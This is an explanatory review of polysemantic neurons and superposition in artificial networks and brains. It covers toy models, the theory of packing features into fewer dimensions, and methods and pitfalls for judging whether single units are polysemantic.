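# Polysemantic Neurons in Artificial Networks and in Brains: What Counts as Evidence of Superposition

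## Neurons, features and the claim of superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The term comes from research on artificial neural networks, and neuroscientists have recently begun to apply it to cells in the human brain. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping patterns of activity. If that is right, even careful study of individual neurons will give a confusing picture, because the features lie in combinations of neurons.

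Neurons that respond to unrelated things are easy to find. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts two cases that Dreyer and colleagues reported in 2024 from ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. One unit near the network's output responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

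### What researchers measure

An artificial unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. One simple activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the weights and bias as fixing a flat boundary through the space of possible inputs, with the unit on to one side and off to the other. Researchers can read every unit's exact output on any input, and running the same input again normally gives the same number.

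A biological neuron emits brief electrical pulses called spikes. Experimenters usually define its "response" as the number of spikes in a chosen time window, such as the half second after a picture appears or the duration of a spoken word. The measured response can change with the choice of window, and it varies between repeated showings of the same picture.

Recording methods differ in how well they isolate a single cell. A thin electrode picks up voltage changes from the cells around its tip, and researchers then sort the spikes by shape and attribute each shape to one cell. Where sorting fails, they can still use the pooled signal, called multi-unit activity. *Synchronous Activity in the Auditory Forebrain Represents Temporal Landmarks*, a study of birds, takes both its single units and its multi-unit signal from the same 500 to 9,000 Hz band of the recording, so the difference between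 them lies in the analysis. If sorting merges a cell that responds to dogs with a neighbour that responds to clocks, the merged "unit" looks just like a polysemantic neuron. In people, such recordings depend on medical need. Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, describe 498 neurons from 15 patients whose electrodes served to locate the source of epileptic seizures.

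Calcium imaging can cover many more cells at once. A microscope films a fluorescent indicator that brightens as calcium enters an active cell, which gives a slower and less direct signal than the spikes. *Sensorimotor integration enhances temperature stimulus processing* continues work on larval zebrafish that found neurons across the brain that jointly encode temperature and the animal's own behaviour.

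Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is much coarser. It tracks blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain very many cells. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports that extensive study of the human language network has found no reliable separation between grammar and meaning at the level of voxels. This doesn't show whether individual cells separate the two, since a voxel that responds to both could contain one set of cells for grammar and another for meaning.

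### Three features in two units

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "contains a dog", but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people can understand, which excludes any that a network has discovered and people have not. The third, which they adopt as a working definition, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. Neuroscientists have the same problem. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn that "feature" and "variable" are vague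 terms. An experimenter may count position as one variable, even though it has two coordinates, but count position in a context as two variables.

Suppose, though, that the features are known. Take a layer with two units, A and B, and three features: dog, clock and lipstick. The activity of the layer at any moment is a pair of numbers, which is to say a point in a plane, and a plane has two dimensions. Each feature gets a feature direction, the pattern of activity across the units that stands for it:

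| Feature | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Lipstick | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Drawn as arrows, these patterns point 120 degrees apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this arrangement. The numbers are activity before any ReLU, so they can be negative. When several features are present, their patterns add. You can read a feature back by multiplying each unit's activity by that unit's number in the feature's row and adding the two products.

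A picture with only a dog in it puts A at 1 and B at 0. The reading for dog is then correctly 1, but the readings for clock and lipstick are each −0.5 when they should be 0. These errors are called interference, and they arise because the arrows are not at right angles. Applying a ReLU to the readings sets both negative values to 0, so all three are correct. The same holds for a clock alone or a lipstick alone, at any strength, so two units can represent three features that appear one at a time.

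Features interfere with each other when they are active together. With a dog and a clock in the same picture, A stands at 0.5 and B at 0.87, and both features read 0.5, half their true value. With all three features present at equal strength, the patterns cancel and the layer shows zero activity, so no method of reading it can distinguish that picture from an empty one. The scheme therefore works to the extent that features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active and they seldom occur together. Interference is severe with three directions in a plane, but as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a wide layer can hold a great many features with only slight interference between any two.

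A unit that responded only to dogs would be monosemantic. Units A and B are polysemantic, since A's activity changes with all three features and B's rises for clocks and falls for lipstick. Superposition is a property of the layer as a whole. It means that the features lie along overlapping directions but can still be recovered, a requirement that *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) formalizes. In the strong form of superposition, the layer has more recoverable features than dimensions, as in this example.

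### Two vocabularies

For about a hundred years, most neuroscientists worked within the "neuron doctrine", which held that the single neuron is both the anatomical and the functional unit of the nervous system. Understanding a neuron meant finding the specific feature of the world that activated it. Black and colleagues list some of the successes: cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches, cells in the visual cortex that detect edges, and cells further along the visual pathway that detect faces. Research on concept cells, human neurons that respond to one person, place or thing in many forms, belongs to the same tradition. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) describe these cells as apparently unaffected by context.

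The doctrine did less well in the areas that plan and control movement. Vaccari and colleagues report that neurons in motor cortex followed the speed and path of a movement as well as muscle force and the torque at the joints, and that the correlation between a cell and a movement could shift over time. Meanwhile, new equipment let experimenters record many neurons at once, and they turned to population codes, in which a pattern across many cells carries the information. This work led to the term "mixed selectivity", coined for neurons in the prefrontal cortex of animals performing a complex task. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its firing depends on more than one variable. The mixing is linear if the variables' effects add and nonlinear otherwise.

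Machine learning researchers made a similar observation by starting with a unit and asking what makes it fire. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) generated a separate synthetic image for each type of picture that activated a unit, and called units with several types "multifaceted". Their example was a grocery-store unit that has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront, which look different but are related. According to Black and colleagues, a supplement to the same work and a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues were perhaps the first to identify units in image classifiers that responded to things with no evident connection. Geva and colleagues later counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Elhage and colleagues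 then linked polysemanticity to superposition by training very small networks on artificial data and showing that these networks store more sparse features than they have dimensions.

"Superposition" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace it to Smolensky, who in 1990 defined a superpositional representation as one in which the pattern for a combination is the sum of the patterns for its parts. The pattern for "an elephant and a pink ball" would be the elephant pattern plus the pink-ball pattern. Klindt and colleagues find that an image network comes close to this. But patterns can also add in this way when every feature has its own dimension, so additivity alone is not evidence that features outnumber dimensions.

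Many authors treat "mixed selectivity" in neuroscience and "polysemanticity" in machine learning as two names for one thing. Black and colleagues say in a footnote that neuroscience calls polysemanticity mixed selectivity. In a survey of methods that the two fields could share, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) call mixed selectivity "a similar notion". Saha and colleagues go further in their introduction, describing units that respond to combinations of features as "often known as superposition", though they distinguish the ideas later in the paper.

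Mixed selectivity is not the same as polysemanticity, which requires that the causes of a neuron's firing be unrelated. Vaccari and colleagues count the "gain field", an old finding in the parietal cortex, as a case of mixed selectivity. In a gain field, a neuron's response to something seen is multiplied by a factor that depends on where the eyes point. The firing depends on two variables, but they are related, unlike lipstick and wild boars, because an animal needs both to know where an object is.

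### Three questions

Much of the disagreement about polysemantic neurons comes from treating three questions as one: whether a neuron's response is reliable, whether the things that cause it are unrelated, and whether the population of neurons holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

In an artificial network, the same picture produces essentially the same number every time. If A and B were cells in a brain, their responses would vary. A cell that averages five spikes per picture will sometimes produce eight for reasons unrelated to the picture. If it is shown a thousand pictures once each, some of its strongest responses will be due to chance. The pictures that produced its strongest responses will therefore look miscellaneous, and the cell will look polysemantic.

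Repeated measurements can show whether a unit responds reliably to several things, but not whether those things are unrelated. If the features in the example were dog, wolf and fox instead of dog, clock and lipstick, the numbers in the table and the reliability of both units would stay the same, but it would not be surprising for a unit to tell members of the dog family apart. The judgement also depends on how narrowly the categories are drawn. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, describe a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the category is mammals and polysemantic if it is species. In language, a unit that seems to respond to two unrelated meanings may be responding to a word they share, such as "bank" in sentences about rivers and about money. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separates the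 two possibilities by comparing sentence pairs that share a word, a sense, both or neither, and measuring how far the active neurons overlap in each case.

Even if the causes are unrelated, the population may hold no more features than dimensions. If we drop lipstick from the example and give dog the pattern (0.71, 0.71) and clock the pattern (−0.71, 0.71), unit B rises for both dogs and clocks, while unit A rises for dogs and falls for clocks. Both units are as polysemantic as before. But the two feature directions are perpendicular, so each feature can be read back exactly, even when both are present, and a ReLU has no interference to remove. Shi and colleagues use this case, in which the feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes, to show that the responses of neurons depend on the choice of coordinates while the overlap between features does not. A researcher looking only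 at unit B could not tell this layer from one with three features.

Something like the turned arrangement occurs in trained networks. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them at each time step, on 11 simple cognitive tasks, then tried to disable one task while sparing another. They compared two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with a smooth activation function called tanh, removing selected units scored 0.00 for selective damage. Removing selected directions scored 0.37 after a rotation of the axes and 0.47 after a more general linear change. The tasks were therefore separable by direction but not by unit. The experiment did not test whether each task's share of the activity held features in superposition. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables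 generalization across spatial position* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the brain. In a pursuit game, single neurons carried information about gaze and the positions of the player, the prey and the predator, but across the population these signals lay in mostly separate subspaces.

Elhage and colleagues argue that there is reason to expect single units to be meaningful because an activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with the units' axes. Superposition is one explanation for features that don't line up, and it would produce polysemantic units. Polysemantic neurons in the hippocampus therefore support the idea that the brain uses superposition, as Yan and Hayden write, but the support is weak because a rotation would produce such neurons too. A stronger case needs a list of features, an estimate of each feature's direction,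 and a demonstration that more features can be read back than there are dimensions. Experimenters choose the features in a toy model, but they have to discover them in a trained network or a brain.

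## What theory says must be shown beyond a neuron with several responses

Researchers write the idea behind the dog, clock and lipstick example as an equation. For a layer of M units that represents N features, the equation is h = Wf, where h is the layer's activity, f lists the strengths of the features in one input, and the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. The activity is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

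Prieto and colleagues built a definition of superposition on this equation in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, and Shi and colleagues adopt it in their survey of the theory. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions. First, each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set. Two directions overlap unless they are perpendicular, which means that multiplying them unit by unit and adding the products gives zero. Second, a single decoder must recover every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. A decoder is any fixed rule that turns the layer's activity back into feature strengths.

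R² measures how well a decoder recovers a feature. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's average squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and a decoder that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, every feature in the set must score at least 0.9. The average error weights each kind of input by how often it occurs, so a decoder can fail completely on a rare combination of features and still pass.

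Two features can meet these conditions even when overlapping has no benefit. Suppose dog has the pattern (1, 0) and clock has the pattern (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. The directions overlap, and anyone who knows them can recover both features exactly by solving two equations in two unknowns. So the pair is in superposition, but two units could hold two features without any overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that meet both conditions together, divided by the number of dimensions M. The three arrows at 120 degrees have a packing degree of 3/2 if the features are rare enough. Any value above 1 is superposition in the strong sense, because perpendicular directions can't outnumber dimensions.

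The packing degree depends on the layer, the type of decoder, the tolerance and the feature frequencies. The same W can have a packing degree above 1 with one decoder and 0 with another. For a brain area, the number of dimensions in the denominator is also unknown.

The definition rules out the rotated layer described earlier, in which dog has the pattern (0.71, 0.71) and clock has (−0.71, 0.71). Multiplying these patterns unit by unit gives −0.5 and 0.5, which add up to zero, so the overlap condition fails even though both units respond to both features. The same can happen in a layer of any size. A layer of a thousand units could hold a thousand perpendicular features, and after a random rotation every unit would respond at least a little to all of them. A researcher who catalogued the units' responses would find that every unit was polysemantic, even though the layer had no superposition.

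### Two features in one unit

Suppose a single unit represents two features, dog (f₁) and clock (f₂), each present (1) or absent (0) independently with probability p = 0.05. The dog feature raises the unit's activation and the clock feature lowers it, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder estimates the dog feature as the positive part of h and the clock feature as the positive part of −h.

| Input | Probability | h | Dog reading | Clock reading |
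|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder errs only when both features are present, which happens with probability p² = 0.0025. It then misses both, so its squared error averages 0.005 in total, or 0.0025 per feature. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p) = 0.0475, so R² is 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.947. This passes at a tolerance of 0.1, where the packing degree is 2, but narrowly fails at 0.05.

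The best linear decoder for the dog is 0.05 + 0.5h, which gives 0.55 for a dog alone, when the correct value is 1, and −0.45 for a clock alone, when the correct value is 0. Its R² is exactly 0.5, and making the features rarer doesn't help, because it is wrong whenever either feature appears. The ReLU decoder does improve as the features get rarer, since it is wrong only when both appear together. Above p = 1/3, the linear decoder scores better.

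If the unit instead responds only to the dog and the clock is always reported as absent, the dog is always reported correctly but every clock is missed. The total error is then 0.05, ten times the error with sharing. In general, the error is 2p² with sharing and p without it, so with these decoders sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

In a linear probe, a very common test, a researcher looks for the weighted sum of unit activities that best predicts whether a feature is present. A probe on the unit in this example would score 0.5 for a feature that a slightly more capable decoder recovers almost perfectly. A poor probe score therefore shows only that no linear rule predicts the feature well from those units, not that the feature is absent.

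A good probe score does not show that a network uses the probed feature. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues on random one-layer networks. With enough units, a suitably chosen weighted sum of the activity reveals whether any given pair of input features is present together, even though the network was never trained to compute this. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

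### Does training find such arrangements?

Elhage and colleagues tested whether such a scheme occurs in practice by training small networks to pass known features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. Each feature was 0 with a probability the experimenters set, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network computed h = Wf, read each feature back along the same direction that encoded it, and added a bias. One version output this result directly, while another applied a ReLU first. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by the importance the experimenters assigned to each feature.

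With 20 features and 5 units, the linear version always kept the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other 15. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones, at first in opposite pairs like the dog and clock above. The less important features started sharing first, and the most important ones started last. When features were very rare, all of them shared. A network with 80 features and 20 units behaved much the same way.

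In the smallest case, a network with two units was given five features. It stored two of them when all five were always present, and four, as two opposite pairs, when each was absent 80 per cent of the time. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its direction had a length near 1, which is a looser test than requiring the network to recover the feature to within a stated tolerance.

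They explain the difference between the two versions by splitting the training error into parts. For a linear network, with the length of a direction written |Wᵢ| and the importance of a feature Iᵢ, it behaves roughly like:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum runs over pairs of different features and grows with any overlap between their directions, whether positive or negative. A linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

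The ReLU reduces the error from overlap because, when a feature appears alone, it removes negative interference without changing the correct reading. A negative bias can also push small positive readings below zero, but it shrinks the correct ones too. Sparsity makes features less likely to appear together. With five features that are each absent 90 per cent of the time, two or more appear together in only about 8 per cent of inputs.

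Small changes in how rare or important features are can determine whether a network uses superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one unit, varying the features' rarity and relative importance. The networks ignored the extra feature, represented both features in the unit, or used the unit for the extra feature alone, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Calculating the error for each candidate arrangement predicted a similar pattern of outcomes.

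Shi and colleagues report an analysis by Scherlis and colleagues of a related model with a different training objective, in which whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis rather than strictly on their rarity. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. Above 3, features of middling importance share dimensions, while the most important ones get their own and the least important get none. Below 3, features do not share dimensions. An on-off feature present 5 per cent of the time has a kurtosis of about 18, and one present half the time has a kurtosis of 1.

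These experiments show that trained networks can use superposition, because the experimenters chose the features and could inspect every direction. How often larger networks do so can't be determined from these results, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### How many features could fit

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, gives an estimate of how many dimensions larger layers need. In the form that Klindt and colleagues use, at most K of the N features are active at once, and recovery succeeds with high probability if the number of dimensions, M, exceeds a number of order K log(N/K). With N = 10,000 and K = 10, the formula gives about 69 dimensions, using the natural logarithm. This leaves out a constant multiplier, so the real requirement might be several times that,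 but it would still be far below 10,000. The saving shrinks quickly as more features are active at once. With 100 active features the formula gives about 460 dimensions, and with 1,000 about 2,300, before the constant.

The estimate assumes that activity is a linear function of the features, as in h = Wf, and that the limit on active features holds. It also requires a suitable W. Random matrices usually work, but a matrix whose directions are well spread out may not. For example, the three arrows at 120 degrees cancel when all three features are present.

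The required width also depends on the decoder. The K log(N/K) figure applies to a decoder that searches, for each input, for a sparse combination of features that would produce the observed activity. Shi and colleagues report a result of Garg and colleagues that a single linear map that works for every such combination needs a width that grows almost with the square of K. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the width needed for the linear map, but only about doubles it for the searching decoder.

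An ordinary network layer applies weights, a bias and a ReLU rather than running a search. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) analysed this simpler decoder in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They considered features that are either on or off, and asked only whether the decoder identifies which ones are on. If the feature directions are well spread and the features switch on at random, it succeeds with high probability for up to order M/log N active features. If it has to succeed on every possible combination of active features, the limit drops to about the square root of M.

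One of the paper's examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, spread so evenly that every two directions overlap by exactly 1/7, some positively and some negatively. With three features active, the readout is at most 3/7 for an absent feature and at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 for a present one, so a threshold between the two always gives the right answer. With four active, both limits are 4/7, and no threshold works for every combination. Yet the paper also shows the decoder correctly identifying a particular set of six active features. A network might seldom encounter the combinations that cause errors.

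The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the decoder knows W. Klindt and colleagues call this unrealistic for a neural network, where researchers have only the activity and must estimate the directions along with the features. One way to do this is with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activity from a few elements of a large learned dictionary. Even if researchers knew W, the formula would give only the number of features a layer could hold. A layer with 69 units, or a few hundred, might have room for 10,000 features but represent only twenty.

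### Sharing with neurons to spare

Lecomte and colleagues found that neurons can share features even when every feature could have its own neuron. A shortage of dimensions, the cause discussed so far, is therefore only one possible cause of sharing. The preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* and the 2024 workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describe the effect.

Their network resembles the one Elhage and colleagues trained, but it has at least as many hidden neurons as features, no biases, and a penalty on the total activity of the hidden layer. Each input contains one feature. At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow while small ones shrink to zero, until each feature depends on a single neuron,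 usually the one on which its initial weight was largest.

Suppose the features for dogs and airplanes start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature triggers the other's output, and training moves at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the dog feature raises the neuron's activation and the airplane feature lowers it. The ReLU on the output then sets the unwanted negative values to zero, so there is no error to correct and both features stay on the neuron.

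The expected number of polysemantic neurons can be calculated by counting pairs of features, of which N features form about N²/2. In a network of M neurons, each pair has a 1 in M chance of being assigned to the same neuron and then a 1 in 2 chance of having opposite signs, which gives about N²/4M polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons and 4 in a network of 4,096. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports that trained networks across that range followed the formula closely. The expected number falls below one only when the network has more than 16,000 neurons.

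The dog and airplane neuron is the arrangement h = f₁ − f₂. Its two feature directions overlap and a ReLU decoder recovers both features, so the pair meets both conditions in the definition of superposition. But a layer with at least as many neurons as features cannot have a packing degree above 1. Finding a few overlapping, recoverable features therefore does not show that the layer holds more features than dimensions.

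A reader of the preliminary report objected that the result probably depends on never showing two features together. If dogs and airplanes sometimes appeared in the same input, they would cancel on the shared neuron, and training would tend to separate them to reduce the resulting error. The reader predicted that sharing would then fall sharply, perhaps to zero. One author agreed that the assumption matters and should be tested, but thought it fairly realistic because most unrelated features seldom occur together. The report also says that its activity penalty is uncommon in modern networks.

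Noise may have the same effect as the penalty. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* names "neural noise" alongside regularization (the general term for penalties of this kind) as a cause of incidental sharing. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training a network to handle random noise adds three implicit terms to the quantity being minimised, and that these terms produce specialised neurons that fire sparsely. Noise could therefore make neurons compete for each feature, as the penalty does, and one neuron could again win two features by chance. Since biological neurons are noisy, this cause is worth considering in brains, although the evidence for it comes from artificial networks.

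### Four causes of the same response

A neuron might respond to both dogs and clocks because the network's feature directions are rotated relative to its neurons, because training happened to put both features on one neuron, because the network stores features redundantly to protect against noise, or because it has fewer dimensions than features. In their 2024 review, Bereska and Gavves treat rotation, redundancy and the shortage of dimensions as competing explanations and adopt the shortage as their working hypothesis.

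Redundancy can also make a neuron respond to several features. If a single neuron carries a feature, any disturbance to that neuron damages the feature. Spreading the feature over many neurons limits the damage, but each neuron then carries parts of several features. This can happen even when there are more neurons than features. With 100 neurons and 10 features, every feature could be spread over all the neurons and still be perpendicular to the other nine.

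Researchers can try to separate these causes in an artificial network by retraining it with a different random start or more neurons. A different start should change which features share a neuron by chance. Adding neurons should relieve a shortage once there are as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment by Stevinson and colleagues in which the feature directions became perpendicular at that point. Chance sharing should persist until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, and rotation can persist with any number of neurons. Neuroscientists can't retrain or widen a brain, so they have to rely on the angles between feature directions and a count of the features they can recover.

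Even in artificial networks, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to a trained model's polysemantic neurons, according to Shi and colleagues.

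## How single units in artificial networks are judged polysemantic

Researchers have to establish that a unit is polysemantic before asking why. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), to be called a "blue" neuron, a unit in a language model must respond strongly whenever the current word is "blue" and stay close to zero otherwise, and changing its activity must push the model's output towards or away from blue-related ideas. Nobody can check this on every possible input, so researchers rely on partial tests.

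### The strongest responses

As Black and colleagues describe, researchers usually find polysemantic units by running a large dataset through a network, collecting the inputs that activate a unit most, and noticing that these inputs fall into distinct groups. One unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. A unit in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

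Looking only at the pictures that activate a unit most can miss a weaker response. Suppose a unit's activity is 1 for a dog and 0.5 for a clock. In any dataset with at least twenty dogs, the top twenty pictures will all show dogs, and the unit will look monosemantic however many clocks there are.

Top examples can also suggest too narrow a label. Dravid and colleagues compared two units from the same layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B. An automated labeller had marked both units' strongest responses on a large collection of general text as related to JavaScript. The researchers then used each unit to pick JavaScript out of a pool of code in six programming languages, keeping the functions that produced the highest average activity. They scored each selection by F1, which combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of all the JavaScript functions that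 were selected. A perfect selection scores 1. One unit scored 0.98 and the other 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection, apparently because the second unit also responded to PHP and other web code.

### Random directions look meaningful too

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran an important check on this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT, an early language model, turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They used about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels.

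The researchers took the ten sentences in one collection that produced the highest values for a randomly chosen neuron. They did the same for random directions, each a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators examined each set without knowing how it was chosen and recorded whether the sentences shared a pattern.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
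|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with about 5 for random sentences. The samples are too small for the counts to rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points either way. But the counts do show that a researcher should expect a coherent set of top examples from almost any direction in this space.

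Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the top sentences show a different pattern in each. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from the question-answering dataset began with dates, and in the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Unusual sentences contributed to the effect, but it persisted without them. The most distant 1 per cent of the Quora questions supplied 48 per cent of that collection's top examples. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, averaging from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

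A researcher with only the Quora questions would have called neuron 221 monosemantic, while one with all four collections would have called it polysemantic. Neither label would show that training had given the neuron a special role, because a random direction could get the same label. Top examples are a good source of hypotheses, but a pattern in them counts as evidence about a unit only if it holds on different data and is clearer than the patterns random directions produce. The problem extends beyond BERT, as Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that units in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

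The control is weaker evidence about other kinds of unit. BERT's 768 numbers are not the direct output of an activation function, so the usual reason for expecting single units to be meaningful hardly applies to them. Units with their own activation function might outperform random directions by a wider margin.

### Images made to order

Researchers can also generate an image and adjust it step by step to raise a unit's activity, so they aren't limited to the images in any one dataset. AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety, describes a unit whose generated images show cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

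Researchers who generated large batches of images to activate a unit like this one found only cats and cars. This counts against the unit detecting something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, and in favour of two unrelated features. If it detected sleekness, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also activate it, and some of them should appear in the images.

Every other proposed link between the images needs its own check. For example, a pair of bright round spots would link a cat's eyes to a car's headlights, but it would not explain why the unit responds to legs, and owls should then activate the unit too. The test also depends on how varied the images are. A procedure that always maximizes the unit's activity may keep producing the same few subjects and never produce one that activates the unit moderately.

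### Responses across the whole range

Researchers can study a unit below its highest activity by sorting all the inputs by how active they make it, dividing them into bands and comparing the bands. Bolukbasi and colleagues used five equal bands and counted how often each of 915 common tokens (words or pieces of words) appeared in each band. If a token becomes steadily more or less frequent from the lowest band to the highest, the neuron tracks something connected with it. Five counts in random order would rise or fall steadily only 1.7 per cent of the time.

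Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend. Only 1.9 per cent did so in all four collections, but chance would have produced almost none. BERT's neurons therefore carry some information that holds across different kinds of text, although most of what a researcher finds in one collection is specific to it. The method is poor at separating monosemantic from polysemantic units because a token is a crude substitute for a feature. For example, the word "can" showed a steady trend along 120 of the 768 neurons, but it would be implausible to call them all "can" neurons.

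### Explanations that predict activity

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A model then predicted the neuron's activity on each token from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 and that the vast majority scored poorly. The explanations captured more than half the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

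These figures are dated, and they depend on the explainer as well as the neurons, since people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. A low score does not show that a neuron is polysemantic, because, as OpenAI points out, the neuron might represent either many concepts or a single concept that people have no word for.

High scores proved unreliable too. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. On average, only 64 per cent of the words that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and half of the words that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, the original score barely correlated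 with accuracy on the new test (−0.1).

The reason is how OpenAI computed the score, which used ten text excerpts per neuron: five with very high activity and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is given the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong half the time, but the error shows up only if an excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, five random excerpts will include one about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the wrong explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

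They also tested whether the model used the neurons, by replacing a neuron's value with its value on a different input. The model's answers showed little or no sign of the expected change, so these neurons also failed the last part of the "blue" standard.

### Counting a unit's concepts

Newer methods allow several explanations per unit, because a single short one suits only a monosemantic unit. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have a language model list everything that seems to activate a neuron and split the list into single conditions. A clustering program then groups conditions with similar wording or meaning, and each group counts as one concept. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 concepts in the four layers examined in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

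These averages cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may be more polysemantic than the rest. The method also groups descriptions rather than inputs, so the count can rise when the language model describes one thing in several ways. For one Llama neuron, the final list of six concepts included both the "#" that starts a Python comment and the first character of a comment line, which in Python are often the same character.

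*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also starts from several descriptions but scores their average similarity in meaning instead of counting groups. Low similarity indicates polysemanticity. *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses no descriptions and measures how much the tokens that most activate a neuron differ in meaning. This measure averages a neuron's activity over every occurrence of a token, so it can't detect a neuron that responds to "bank" only in sentences about rivers.

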